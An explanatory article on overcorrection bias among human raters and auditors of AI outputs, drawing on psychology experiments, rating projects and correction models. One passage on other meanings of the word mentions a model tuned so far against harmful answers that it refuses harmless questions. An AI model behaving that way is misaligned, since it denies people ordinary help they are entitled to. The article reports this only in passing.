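# Overcorrection bias in human raters and auditors of AI outputs

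## What raters and auditors do, and what correcting for bias means

Overcorrection bias is the error people make when they try to keep a suspected bias out of a judgement and push the judgement too far the other way. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers depend on people to score what their systems write. Suppose a rater firmly believes that cities should cap rents, and her employer has told her to be neutral. She is scoring two answers to a question about rent control, one in favour and one against, which are equally accurate and well argued. She prefers the answer in favour, suspects that her politics are the reason, and lowers its score. If she takes off exactly what her politics added, the two scores will be equal, but she has no direct way of knowing how much that is.

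Real raters work under instructions like hers. In its December 2019 guidelines, Google told the people who evaluate its search results that ratings "should not be based on personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs, or political views" (Search Engine Land, 2019). It also told them to work from the guidelines' instructions and examples. When those don't cover a case, a rater who notices a political preference of her own has to decide what to do about it.

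### Raters, auditors and the uses of their work

A rater scores or compares AI outputs so that developers can train or evaluate a model. Raters usually judge many outputs and work quickly. Some give each output a number on a scale, such as 1 to 7, while others choose between two outputs for the same prompt.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pairwise project in which more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions compared answers from 17 language models. Each rater chose a whole number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), excluding zero, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Raters could reject a pair as invalid, but they could not call two good answers a draw. A rater comparing the two rent-control answers would have to favor one, and a slight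 remaining bias or a slight overcorrection would be enough to decide which.

Raters also sort outputs into categories. For *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), two people read models' answers to political questions and marked each as a refusal, an evasion, a survey of several reasonable views, an answer that declared its own slant, a neutral answer that did none of these things, or a biased answer. Their labels matched a model's labels for the same answers 75% of the time on average. Agreement was above 85% on most tasks and lower on tasks about political opinions, conspiracies and universal rights. Raters' own views might well affect their labels most on such topics, though agreement figures cannot show that they did.

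Developers use many of these judgements to train a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict which outputs people would prefer and can then score new outputs in their place. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this lets developers automate human judgement and use it to improve a language model at scale. A consistent bias in the ratings can therefore affect far more outputs than the raters saw. Researchers also use ratings in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and companies use them to decide what to release. Google describes a similar process for its search engine, in which raters compare current results with those from a proposed improvement and the company uses the ratings to check that the change works as intended.

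An auditor examines a model's behaviour and reports a finding that others will act on or dispute. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), for example, audits three language models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen) as annotators for social science. The models sorted tweets about abortion by stance. According to the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, but Zephyr labelled only 27.9% as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen 43.9%. All three models shifted tweets towards the category for no stance. A social scientist who relied on Zephyr would have underestimated opposition by almost 40 percentage points. The researchers limit their claim to this one task.

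That audit compared labels with a fixed reference. Other audits leave more to the auditor, who may have to choose which questions to ask a model, what counts as a balanced answer and how strongly to word the conclusion. An auditor worried about her own political bias could adjust for it in any of these choices. Her adjustment could change the whole finding, whereas a rater's changes only one score among thousands. This is an inference from how the two jobs work, and the abortion audit did not test it.

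### Bias and noise

Bias is error that consistently goes in one direction, while noise is error with no consistent direction. The rent-control rater is biased if, across many pairs of equally good answers, she scores the answer in favour of rent control higher on average. She is noisy if she scores the same pair differently on Monday and Thursday for reasons unrelated to the answers.

The ratings that Wang and colleagues collected illustrate the difference. Over all 40,476 comparisons, the mean preference was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.950. Individual choices varied widely, partly because some answers were better than others and partly through noise. But raters overall barely favoured the answer shown first, since such a habit would have pulled the mean well below zero. On coding tasks the mean was −0.128, a slight lean towards the first answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that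 such slight leans may come from uneven placement of models or from the raters themselves. These means would not reveal even a large political bias if answers of either slant appeared first equally often.

High agreement among raters does not rule out bias. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped pairs where those ratings differed by more than two points. Agreement was then 0.890 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI selected annotators who agreed with each other at a high rate (76%). Both practices reduce noise but do not remove a bias that the raters share, because raters who all overcorrect by the same amount will agree as closely as raters who do not correct at all.

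### The size of a correction

Let b stand for the raw bias, the gap in scores that a rater's own preference would produce between two equally good outputs if she did nothing about it. Let c stand for the correction, the amount by which she deliberately shifts her judgement to remove the bias she suspects. If the gap is the score of the output she favours minus the score of the other, then:

observed gap = true quality difference + b − c + noise

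The residual bias, b − c, is what remains after the correction. In the rent-control case the two answers are equally good, so the observed gap consists of residual bias and noise.

The social theorist Jon Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, warned that people who try to debias their own judgement easily fall into "insufficient correction, unnecessary correction, or overcorrection". To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose that the rater's politics add 0.8 points, on a 7-point scale, to the answer she likes. A positive residual in the table means that this answer still scores higher after she corrects for her bias, and a negative one means that the answer she dislikes does.

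| Correction (c) | Residual bias (0.8 − c) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.8 | No correction |
| 0.5 | +0.3 | Undercorrection |
| 0.8 | 0 | Exact correction |
| 1.1 | −0.3 | Overcorrection, with a smaller error than no correction |
| 1.6 | −0.8 | Overcorrection, with an error of the same size |
| 2.0 | −1.2 | Overcorrection, with a larger error |

Econlib (2010) quotes a 1994 review by Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke of laboratory studies in which experimenters drew people's attention to a possible bias. In some studies the warning changed nothing, and in some it removed the bias. In others people adjusted too little (undercorrection) or too much (overcorrection).

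Correction is unnecessary when b = 0. If the rater's politics never affected her scores and she takes off 0.5 points anyway, the residual is −0.5, and her attempt at fairness creates a bias against her own side. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) reports this pattern in an experiment on persuasion. When participants thought carefully about a message, the speaker's likeability did not affect their attitudes. When the experimenters asked such participants to correct for the speaker, the dislikeable speaker became more persuasive than the likeable one.

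Petty and colleagues also point out that people can be wrong about the direction of the bias, a mistake missing from Elster's list. The rent-control rater might believe she is too hard on her own side and add, say, 0.5 points to an answer already scored 0.8 points too high. Then c is −0.5 and the residual is +1.3.

Overcorrecting for a bias is often better than not correcting at all. If the raw bias is b and the rater corrects by c, the error is b without the correction and the difference between b and c with it. Overcorrection is therefore worse than no correction only when c is more than 2b. For a raw bias of 0.8 points, the break-even correction is 1.6. A rater who takes off 1.1 points ends up 0.3 from equal treatment, as does one who takes off 0.5, and both do better than a rater who takes off nothing. When b is zero, the break-even point is also zero, so any correction does harm.

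Another experiment by Petty and colleagues allows a rough calculation with real data. They had 120 students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of compulsory exams before graduation, from a speaker who had either praised the university or criticised it. Among students who received no warning, support for the exams was 0.53 higher, in standardised units, with the likeable speaker than with the dislikeable one, which gives an estimate of b. Among students told not to let their opinion of the speaker influence them, the gap was −0.30. The implied correction is 0.83, which is between b and 2b, so on these figures the warned students overcorrected but still treated the two speakers more equally than the unwarned students did. The estimate is loose, since Petty and colleagues describe the reversal as slight and treat the speaker's effect as having disappeared. The students were also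 judging a policy after reading a speech, which is a different task from rating a chatbot's outputs.

Correcting for a bias reduces it as long as the correction is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the bias. Elster's conclusion from his three traps, that deliberate attempts at debiasing are "of little value", therefore holds only if people often correct for biases they do not have, correct in the wrong direction, or correct by more than twice the bias. Experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

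A rater may not be able to correct for a known bias by simply subtracting it. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias considers someone who always overestimates a certain probability by 0.2 and who, it seems, need only subtract 0.2. The writer doubted that it was so easy. He knew that he tended to swing too late at a softball, and he was sure that effort could correct this at least in part. But he thought that a person in the middle of a task may be unable to worry about a bias and still do the rest of the task well. If that applies to raters, a rater who concentrates on correcting for her politics may read the answers less closely, which would make her ratings noisier.

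A rater may not know whether she has any bias to correct. Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke (2002), in *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, describe a partner in a law firm, Ms. Green, who takes an immediate dislike to a young African-American candidate, argues against hiring him and then wonders whether his race influenced her. She cannot observe how her impression formed. Suppose a rater in the same position thinks her bias before correction is equally likely to be 0.8 points or zero. Whether she corrects by the full 0.8 or not at all, she has an even chance of being exactly right and an even chance of being 0.8 points out. If she corrects by 0.4, she will certainly be 0.4 points out. Correcting by half is better only if one error of 0.8 points does more damage than two errors of 0.4.

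A rater's corrections can also be right on average even when each one is wrong. For example, a rater with a raw bias of 0.8 points might subtract nothing on half of her pairs and 1.6 points on the other half. Her mean correction matches her bias, but she misjudges every pair by 0.8 points. She would seem unbiased to anyone who looked only at her pooled ratings.

To show that someone has overcorrected, an observer needs independent evidence of what an unbiased judgement would have been. The journal article *Overcorrection* describes a hiring study that provides this. Participants evaluated two job candidates who each had two positive letters of recommendation. The second also had a negative letter that later turned out to be irrelevant. Without that letter, participants had the same information about both candidates, so the second candidate's rating should have matched the first's, but they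 rated the second higher. There is no such comparison for the rent-control rater. If she scores the answer she agrees with 0.3 points below the other, she may have overcorrected, but the gap could equally be noise or a real difference in quality.

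## How to tell overcorrection from effects that resemble it

A rater who scores her own side's answer 0.3 points below the other may have overcorrected, but the gap alone cannot show it, because an observer never sees the raw bias (b) and the correction (c) separately. Leaving noise aside, each of these combinations gives the same gap of −0.3:

| True quality difference | Raw bias (b) | Correction (c) | What happened |
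|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.8 | 1.1 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Unnecessary correction |
| −0.3 | +0.8 | 0.8 | Exact correction, and her side's answer is worse |
| −0.8 | +0.8 | 0.3 | Undercorrection, and her side's answer is much worse |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | No correction, and she is harder on her own side from the start |

The undercorrecting rater still favours her own side by half a point. A manager who looked only at the gap might tell her to stop being so hard on her own side, and her ratings would get worse.

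### The minimum design

To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to randomly assign raters to do the same task with or without an instruction to correct for bias. She also needs a reference for the unbiased answer, which can come from outputs of known quality, mirrored pairs (two outputs matched in quality and form that favour opposite sides) or raters with no stake in the issue.

Suppose people with no stake in rent policy score the two rent-control answers equally. Committed supporters who receive no instruction score the answer in favour 0.8 points higher than the other, and supporters told to set their politics aside score it 0.3 points lower. If the raters with no stake are a fair reference, b is 0.8 and the instructed supporters corrected by 1.1, so they overcorrected by 0.3.

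Without the raters who have no stake, the researcher would still know that the instruction moved the scores by 1.1 points, but not whether that was too much. If those raters had also shown a gap of −0.3, the instructed supporters would have been exactly right. From the instructed supporters alone, she could not tell whether they overcorrected, were ever biased or even responded to the instruction. A gap of zero among them would be just as hard to interpret because, as Petty and colleagues note, a bias can disappear without any correction when people's reactions to the arguments overwhelm it.

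Their second persuasion experiment shows why the uninstructed group matters. Students rated their support for compulsory exams on a scale from −16 to 16. Among inattentive readers who received no instruction, the likeable speaker won 6.14 points more support than the dislikeable one. Among careful readers who received no instruction, the difference was only 0.57 points. The instruction to correct had a similar effect on both groups, even though one had a large bias to remove and the other had almost none. But the experiment had only 56 students in eight conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in the instruction's effect on the two groups.

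The uninstructed group measures raw bias imperfectly, because people may correct without being told to. Students who received no instruction rated their efforts to ignore their feelings about the speaker at 6.9 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 8.2 for those who received it. If the uninstructed supporters of rent control had already corrected by 0.2 points, their raw bias would be 1.0 and the instructed group's correction would be 1.3, but the residual would still be −0.3. The design therefore shows the direction of the final error better than it measures b or c.

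Researchers can create a reference by fixing quality in advance, as Petty and colleagues did by writing strong and weak versions of the speech. One strong argument was that graduates' starting salaries had risen by over $4,000 where such exams existed, and one weak argument was that exams motivated students by making them more anxious. Students found the strong version more persuasive by about the same margin whether or not they had been told to correct, which suggests that the instruction did not make them read more closely. A developer could likewise plant errors in an AI output, but the quality of real outputs is rarely known.

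If a mirrored pair is well matched, the unbiased gap is zero. *An Overcorrection Framing Effect* (2020) reports three experiments on pairs that match almost perfectly, because both versions state the same fact, such as "99% pure" and "1% impure". People usually preferred the positive wording. They responded more favourably to the negative wording when the experimenters prompted them to consider the complementary information or described the source as untrustworthy. Political answers are harder to match, because the evidence may favour one side even when a developer has equalised their length, tone and number of citations. Raters with no stake in the issue can help check the match, but people who do not care about rent policy may know too little about it to notice a mistake.

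A neutral reference can also show which judgement moved. In the first experiment by Petty and colleagues, the instruction raised support for the dislikeable speaker's proposal from −0.35 to 0.23, in standardised units. It lowered support for the likeable speaker's proposal from 0.18 to −0.07, but this change was not statistically significant. No group read the speech without learning about the speaker, so Petty and colleagues could not tell whether the original bias came from liking one speaker, disliking the other or both. Researchers have the same problem when raters only choose between two outputs. If raters score each output separately, a researcher can see whether they marked their own side down or the other side up.

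### Rival explanations for a reversed gap

Even with the full design, a researcher may know that an instruction reversed the gap without knowing why. Raters who are told to be neutral learn that somebody cares whether they are. A rater might think her side's answer deserves a 6 but enter a 5 to look impartial. She isn't trying to remove a bias, so this is not correction in the sense used here, even though a reward model trained on her scores would learn the same thing. If raters reverse the gap to look impartial, the reversal should shrink when they rate in private.

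The nearest evidence comes from experiments that Martin et al. published in 1990. They first brought certain character traits to participants' minds in an obvious way, then asked for impressions of a person. Participants who expected the researchers to examine their individual ratings judged the person as fitting those traits less, while those who expected their ratings only to be averaged with the group's judged the person as fitting them more. Martin et al. attribute the difference to effort rather than to people correcting for show, since correcting takes work and people may not bother when nobody will look at their individual ratings. A comparison of public and private ratings of AI outputs would therefore also need to check effort. It could include some pairs in which one answer is clearly better, to see whether private raters still notice.

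A committed rater may also hold her own side to a higher standard. She knows the best case for rent control, so she notices when an answer leaves it out, and a poor argument for her cause may annoy her more than a poor argument against it. Her raw bias is then negative before anyone asks her to be fair, so the gap should be below zero in the uninstructed group too. The uninstructed supporters in the example had a gap of +0.8, which counts against this explanation unless the instruction itself made raters stricter. Asking raters what is wrong with each answer would help, because a rater with a stricter standard should be able to name faults in her own side's answer, while one who simply took off a point may not.

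#### Contrast effects

Psychologists call it a contrast effect when a judgement moves away from something in its context, and assimilation when it moves towards it. Bless and Schwarz (2010), in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, stress that these terms describe only the direction of an influence. Overcorrection can produce contrast, but so can an ordinary comparison. In their illustration, people who have Richard Nixon in mind find another politician more trustworthy because he looks better beside Nixon, even if they aren't trying to correct for anything. Similarly, a supporter of rent control who has read its best advocates for years might find a competent AI answer thin by comparison.

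It can be hard to tell overcorrection from effects that resemble it. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) had students do a listening task that included words related to either friendliness or dishonesty. The students then heard about Thomas, a research assistant who gave a friend questions from a coming exam, and rated how likeable he was on a 9-point scale. Students who were not reminded of the listening task liked him more after the friendly words (6.10) than after the dishonest ones (4.95). Among students who were reminded of it, the order reversed (5.60 after the friendly words and 6.95 after the dishonest ones). All the students heard the same story, so without bias there would have been no gap. But nobody had told them to correct their ratings, and Strack and colleagues had not predicted the reversal.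 They call intentional correction a plausible explanation but do not claim to have proved it.

Checking whether the effect spreads to other outputs would help to separate correction from comparison. According to Bless and Schwarz, a contrast that comes from a changed standard of comparison affects everything people judge by that standard. If a brilliant campaign essay has raised a rater's standard, she should also mark down a neutral explanation of how rent caps work, whereas a rater who is correcting for her politics has no reason to.

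The second test is whether the effect persists when raters do a distracting task, such as remembering a number. In another of their experiments, Martin et al. found contrast only among participants who were not distracted; distracted participants showed assimilation. Comparison with a specific example may need much less attention. Bless and Schwarz cite work by Winkielman and colleagues in which contrast appeared even when the example was shown too briefly for people to notice it. Contrast that disappears under distraction is therefore more likely to come from correction than from comparison. Bless and Schwarz caution that the effect of distraction probably depends on the case, so the test is not conclusive.

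Correction also does not always push a judgement away from its context. In a 1993 paper, Petty and colleagues questioned the assumption that contrast results from efforts to correct for assimilation. Bless and Schwarz give the example of someone who rates the weather in Hawaii and then in the Midwest. She is about to give the Midwest a 3, but suspects that it seems so poor only because she has been thinking of Hawaii, so she corrects the rating to a 5, which moves it towards her rating of Hawaii.

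Whether raters see outputs one at a time or side by side could also matter. Bless and Schwarz describe a study in which people rated a face as more attractive when it followed a less attractive one, but as less attractive when the two appeared side by side. If the same holds for AI outputs, which none of these studies tested, raters who score answers one after another could show a contrast effect that raters who compare pairs do not.

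#### Use of the scale and real differences in quality

A rater may also change what she means by a score without changing her opinion. If she lowers all her scores by the same amount, the gap between the two sides stays the same, and if she moves them all closer to the middle, it shrinks but does not reverse. It reverses only if she uses the scale differently for the two sides. For example, she might give one answer a 5 because it is good "for a campaign piece" but judge the other as journalism. Similarly, Bless and Schwarz point out that people can call a 4-foot preschooler tall and a 6-foot basketball player short. Such shifts disappear when people answer in feet or centimetres. For AI outputs, the nearest equivalent would be to ask how many of an answer's ten factual claims have support. If the reversal persists in that count, a change in scale use probably did not cause it. If it disappears,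 the cause is less clear, since a rater might see no need to correct a count for her politics.

Strack and colleagues also asked students to describe Thomas in their own words, and two judges scored the descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which words each student had heard. Among the reminded students, the descriptions were nearly equally favourable after friendly and dishonest words (2.55 and 2.57), although their likeability ratings had reversed. These students may have used the rating scale differently. They may also have deliberately adjusted their ratings without changing their underlying impression, which Strack and colleagues consider one way people correct.

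Finally, the rater may be right that her own side's answer is worse. If the researcher cannot be sure that a pair is properly matched, she can ask both camps to rate it. Let q be the true quality of the answer in favour of rent control minus that of the answer against. If each camp's gap is the score of its own side's answer minus the other's, then, ignoring noise:

supporters' gap = q + supporters' residual bias

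opponents' gap = −q + opponents' residual bias

Averaging the two gaps removes q and leaves the average residual. If both camps show a gap of −0.3, they are on average biased against their own sides by 0.3, however good either answer is. If supporters show −0.3 and opponents +0.3, the average is zero, and the simplest explanation is that the answer in favour is 0.3 points worse. The same figures would appear if the answers were equally good, supporters overcorrected by 0.3 and opponents undercorrected by 0.3, so raters with no stake are still useful for distinguishing the two explanations.

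### Other meanings of "overcorrection"

In work on AI, "overcorrection" can also describe people who become so wary of a system's mistakes that they reject its correct suggestions. They misjudge how far to trust the system, but may not favour one side over another. The word can also describe a model that developers have tuned too far against a fault, such as one trained so hard to avoid harmful answers that it refuses harmless questions. This error is in the model's behaviour, though biased ratings could be one of its causes.

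Legal scholars and psychologists use the word for what happens when people learn that they should ignore information they have already received. *Overcorrection*, a 2004 article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, reviews this research. In the studies it covers, including the one on job candidates and the irrelevant letter, people systematically adjusted past their original judgment, although models of rational thinking assume that they would return to it. *Overcorrection* argues that the same distortion threatens trials, where lawyers often present evidence that others later refute, and that several legal rules about how courts determine facts make sense as protections against it.

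Strack and colleagues describe a mock trial by Hatvany and Strack (1980) in which jurors who saw incriminating evidence and then learned that it was invalid found the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen it. The second group provided a baseline for the unbiased verdict. But the experiment did not establish whether the first group had deliberately corrected too far or whether, for example, discrediting one piece of evidence had made the rest of the case look weaker.

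An auditor could make this error even if she has no political preference. If she reads a complaint that a model favours one party and the complainant then withdraws it, she might judge the model more leniently than if she had never seen the complaint. This is an inference from the hiring and jury studies, which did not involve AI. A researcher could test it by giving some auditors the complaint and its withdrawal, giving others neither, and having both groups examine the same outputs.

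## How people decide how much to correct

An auditor who has read a complaint that turned out to be worthless can undo its influence only if she has some idea how far it swayed her. The rent-control rater likewise has to estimate how far her politics swayed her score. Neither can observe the influence directly, so both have to guess, and any error in the guess carries over into the auditor's finding or the rater's score.

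### What a successful correction requires

Wilson and Brekke argued in their 1994 review that a person can correct a bias accurately only if she notices that something may be biasing her, wants to remove the bias, knows its direction, knows its size and can adjust her judgement to match. The table shows what happens when the rent-control rater, whose politics add 0.8 points to the answer she likes, does not meet one of these conditions.

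| What she needs | What she does without it | Residual bias |
|---|---|---|
| To notice the bias | Leaves the score alone | +0.8 |
| To want to remove it | Leaves the score alone | +0.8 |
| To know its direction | Adds points to the answer she already favours | More than +0.8 |
| To know its size | Takes off too little or too much | Above or below zero |
| To be able to adjust | Takes off less than she means to, or nothing | Usually between 0 and +0.8 |

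A rater may also think she has a bias when she doesn't, in which case any correction she makes is unnecessary. Imagining a bias or overestimating a real one leads her to correct past the point of equal treatment. A rater who never suspects she is biased, or doesn't care, won't make either mistake, so overcorrection is mainly a risk among conscientious raters.

People can think carefully and still not notice a bias. Petty and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students saw an advertisement during a programme that put them in either a pleasant or a neutral mood. The pleasant mood improved students' opinions of the product whether or not they had a reason to think hard about it. In those who did think hard, it also produced more favourable thoughts about the product, and these thoughts improved their opinions. If the same happens to raters, one who reads closely may find good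 reasons for preferring the answer her bias already favoured, and see nothing to correct.

Knowing the size of a bias is harder still. Bryan Caplan, discussing Wilson and Brekke's review for Econlib, says economists would be more inclined to treat a mix of undercorrection and overcorrection as evidence of rationality. Presumably he means that some sensible guesses will be too high and others too low, so the errors roughly cancel. For a panel of raters, this happens only if their guesses scatter around the true value, which they won't if most raters overestimate how much politics sways people.

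### The flexible correction model

Psychologists call a person's own belief about what is distorting her judgement a naive theory of bias. *The Flexible Correction Model* (Wegener and Petty, 1997) makes such beliefs central to its account of how people correct their judgements. As Petty and colleagues summarise the model, a person must first be motivated and able to look for possible biases, and must then find one. She consults her theory of the bias's direction and strength, or forms one on the spot. If she is still motivated and able, she adjusts her judgement in the opposite direction to the bias she believes is there.

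The model is verbal, but a simple version of it fits the notation used so far. Let t be the bias the rater believes she has, and k the share of the intended correction that she manages to carry out. Then:

correction c = k × t

residual bias = b − k × t

The raw bias b has no effect on the correction. If the rent-control rater believes that her politics add 1.6 points when they add 0.8, and she corrects in full, she ends up 0.8 points against her own side. A rater corrects unnecessarily when b is zero and t is not, and t is negative when she is wrong about the direction of her bias. The formula also implies that a tired rater who believes in a bias of 1.6 points but carries out only half the correction takes off exactly 0.8, and so scores the two answers more fairly than if she were rested and corrected in full.

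Petty and colleagues cite experiments by Wegener and Petty (1995) as evidence that people's naive theories often predict both the direction and the size of their corrections, and that correction can create a bias where there was none.

Wegener and three co-authors tested the link in an unpublished study from 1996. In what they presented as a separate study, they first asked participants how static that makes a recording hard to hear affects people's opinions of the speaker and the message. Later in the session, they played participants a persuasive message with such static, then told everyone to correct. Participants who believed that the noise makes people react badly rated the speaker and the message more favourably, as expected if they were compensating for it. Since the researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them at random, something else about the participants could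 explain the link.

A rater who corrects in this way may not be able to describe what she did. Petty and colleagues think that people can use a naive theory in a judgement without knowing it, and that correction may become more automatic with practice. Someone who has scored thousands of political answers could habitually mark her own side down and sincerely report that she makes no adjustment. Nobody in these experiments did that kind of job, so the habit is only a possibility.

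### Correction with and without a bias to remove

If people correct for the bias they believe they have, telling them to be unbiased should change their judgements even when they have no bias. Two persuasion experiments that Petty and colleagues published in 1998 can be used to test this prediction. In the first, a warning to ignore the speaker slightly reversed the likeable speaker's advantage. That change was statistically significant (p < .01), though the original advantage was only marginally significant (p < .10).

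The students also rated the quality of the arguments on an 11-point scale. Both speakers had used the same arguments, but the students rated them 6.90 on average when the speaker was likeable and 6.00 when the speaker was dislikeable. Petty and colleagues found no sign that the warning reduced this difference, although an experiment with 120 students could have missed a modest reduction. The warned students seem to have corrected their opinion of the policy but not of the arguments. If raters do the same, one who scores an answer for accuracy, clarity and overall quality might correct only the overall score.

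The second experiment included students with almost no bias to remove. Petty and colleagues told some students that the exams might begin the following year and gave them a one-digit number to remember, so that they had a reason to read carefully and enough attention to do so. They told the rest that the exams were ten years away and gave them a seven-digit number. All the students read the strong version of the speech. The researchers then told the instructed groups to judge the issue on its merits and set aside their feelings about the speaker.

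Without the instruction, the speaker's likeability affected the careful readers much less than the inattentive ones. The instruction shifted both groups by about the same amount, so the careful readers ended up favouring the speaker they disliked. If they had already noticed the speaker's influence and corrected for it unprompted, the instruction should have added little.

Averaged across both kinds of reader, the instruction raised support for the dislikeable speaker's proposal from 7.21 to 11.64 and lowered support for the likeable speaker's from 10.57 to 9.29. The likeable speaker's lead therefore went from +3.36 to −2.35, so a rough estimate of the correction is 5.71 points. If both kinds of reader corrected by that amount, the inattentive readers' large bias would have nearly disappeared, with the lead falling from +6.14 to +0.43. The careful readers, who had almost no bias to begin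 with, would have overcorrected badly, from +0.57 to −5.14.

This is the cleanest test of unnecessary correction in the two experiments, but it had only about seven students in each condition. The statistical support comes from the instruction's effect across both kinds of reader (p < .02), and Petty and colleagues report no separate test of the reversal among careful readers. The difference in raw bias between the two kinds of reader was only marginally significant (p < .09). The students also received the instruction after reading the speech, whereas raters usually get their guidelines first, which could change how they read as well as how they score.

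In both experiments, most of the change came from students becoming kinder to the speaker they disliked. Petty and colleagues suggest that the students may have thought the likeable speaker had less influence on them, or may have felt a stronger need to correct for dislike than for liking. A rater who corrects for her politics might likewise leave her score for her own side's answer unchanged and raise her score for the other side's.

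#### When people do not want to correct

Some students ignored the instruction. About midway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat Ohio State. The speaker had once worked at Michigan, a rival university, so Petty and colleagues analysed the later sessions separately from the main results. Students in these sessions rated their efforts to ignore their feelings about the speaker at 4.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 7.5 in the earlier sessions. In the later sessions, the instruction made no real difference to these efforts (5.1 with it and 4.8 without) and had no effect on the students' attitudes to the exams.

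Petty and colleagues conclude that people with very strong negative feelings, which perhaps seem justified to them, may not correct even when told to. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, the students knew about the influence and did not want to remove it. Nobody planned this comparison or randomly assigned students to it. If the finding applies to raters, telling a whole panel to be neutral could leave its most committed members undercorrecting while their milder colleagues overcorrect.

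### Subtraction and anchoring

In 1986, the psychologist Leonard Martin proposed a different explanation of overcorrection that does not require anyone to hold a mistaken theory. In his set/reset model, people who suspect an outside influence try to discard the part of their reaction that came from it. But they cannot cleanly separate that part from their real reaction to what they are judging, so they discard some of both.

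Suppose the rent-control rater's first reaction puts the answer she likes 2.0 points above the middle of the scale. Its quality accounts for 1.2 of those points and her politics for 0.8. She subtracts everything that feels like agreement, which comes to 1.3 points because she enjoys reading a clear argument for her own view partly for its clarity and partly because she agrees with it. The answer is now 0.7 points above the middle, while an equally good answer from the other side is 1.2 points above it. She has overcorrected by 0.5 points without estimating how biased she was.

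The model fits the reversal in the experiment about Thomas, and Wilson and Brekke's review describes similar reversals. When people realise that kind thoughts came to mind for an arbitrary reason, they often rate a stranger as less kind than they normally would.

Chien, Wegener and colleagues (2014), in *The Flexible Correction Model*, point out that researchers designed subtraction theories for cases like this, in which the context pulls a judgement towards itself. People sometimes believe that a context has pushed their judgement away, as with the person who raised her rating of Midwestern weather because she had been thinking of Hawaii. A theory of bias can guide that correction as easily as it guides correction for a pull towards the context. Chien and colleagues are not neutral, since they include both Wegener and Petty.

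The first persuasion experiment offers indirect evidence on set/reset. If warned students had discarded some of their favourable reactions to good arguments along with their liking for the speaker, and some of their unfavourable reactions to bad arguments along with their dislike, the strong speech should have lost some of its lead over the weak one. The lead stayed about the same, but Petty and colleagues did not design the comparison to test set/reset, so this is at most mild evidence against it.

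Anchoring and adjustment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1974, leads to undercorrection. People start from an initial value, adjust away from it and stop too soon. For a rater, the initial value would be her first, biased impression. *Of Thoughts Unspoken: Social Inference and the Self-Regulation of Behavior* (1988) describes a similar sequence in judgements of character. People first infer what someone is like from his behaviour and then adjust for the circumstances that constrained him. The adjustment takes more effort than the inference, so a distracted person is likely to adjust too little.

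The three accounts make different predictions for a rater who is tired when she enters her scores, one who reads carefully but doesn't particularly suspect herself of bias, and one who badly wants to be fair and is looking for bias in herself.

| Account | Tired rater | Careful rater | Highly motivated rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible correction | Corrects little, even if she suspects a bias | Corrects only if she happens to suspect a bias | Corrects in full for the bias she believes in, and overcorrects if she exaggerates it |
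| Set/reset | Keeps her first reaction, bias included | Discards the suspect part of her reaction if she senses an outside influence, and some of her real reaction with it | Discards more, and is the most likely to overcorrect |
| Anchoring and adjustment | Stays close to her first impression | Moves further from it but undercorrects | Comes closest to equal treatment, still favouring her own side |

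All three accounts predict that a tired rater will mostly leave her bias uncorrected, so her scores can't help us choose between them. In the experiments by Martin et al., distracted participants showed assimilation, as predicted. The students with the seven-digit number in the second persuasion experiment did correct, but they could probably write the number down before giving their opinions, so they may have been distracted only while reading. A rater who skims an answer may likewise still correct her score.

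The accounts differ most on highly motivated raters. If people always stop adjusting too soon, as anchoring and adjustment holds, a developer can safely tell raters to try harder. Under the set/reset account, the same advice could turn a small bias into a larger one in the other direction. The flexible correction model implies that extra effort will help raters whose beliefs about their bias are roughly right and make those who overestimate it less accurate. The reversals in the persuasion and priming experiments are difficult to explain if people always undercorrect, so anchoring and adjustment cannot be a complete explanation.

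It may still describe some judgements well. Brewer and Chapman (2003) tested an explanation of contrast effects borrowed from research on anchoring. They note that competing theories of contrast need not exclude each other, and cite experiments by Moskowitz and Skurnik in which two theories were needed to explain the results. None of this research has compared the three accounts on people rating AI outputs.

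### Blatant and conditional warnings

Another paper is relevant to unnecessary correction, but its first author, Diederik Stapel, later admitted to fraud in much of his research. Three Dutch universities appointed committees to investigate him, and Levelt, Drenth and Noort (2012) edited the committees' joint report, *Flawed science*. In a letter, Levelt (2013) and his two fellow chairs counted 55 fraudulent publications out of 137 and reported serious evidence of fraud in another 10. They added that most of Stapel's publications showed malpractice short of fraud, including selective analysis and reporting.

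The 1998 paper on warnings dates from Stapel's years in Amsterdam. The Levelt Committee examined his later work at Tilburg, and the Drenth Committee examined the 32 Amsterdam publications. The Drenth Committee could not obtain original data or research materials for any of them, so it looked for suspicious irregularities and statistically improbable results. It graded the signs of fraud in each paper and treated the top two grades, "fairly strong" and "strong", as evidence of fraud.

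Seven of the 32 papers received one of those grades, and the paper on warnings did not. This does not clear the paper, because the committee could not check its data and would also have left a paper with slight signs of fraud off the list. The seven include another paper by Stapel on correction, a 1999 paper about its timing. The investigators also found strong indications of faked data in a third, from 2009. Stapel has said through his lawyer that, as far as he remembers, he committed no fraud in Amsterdam.

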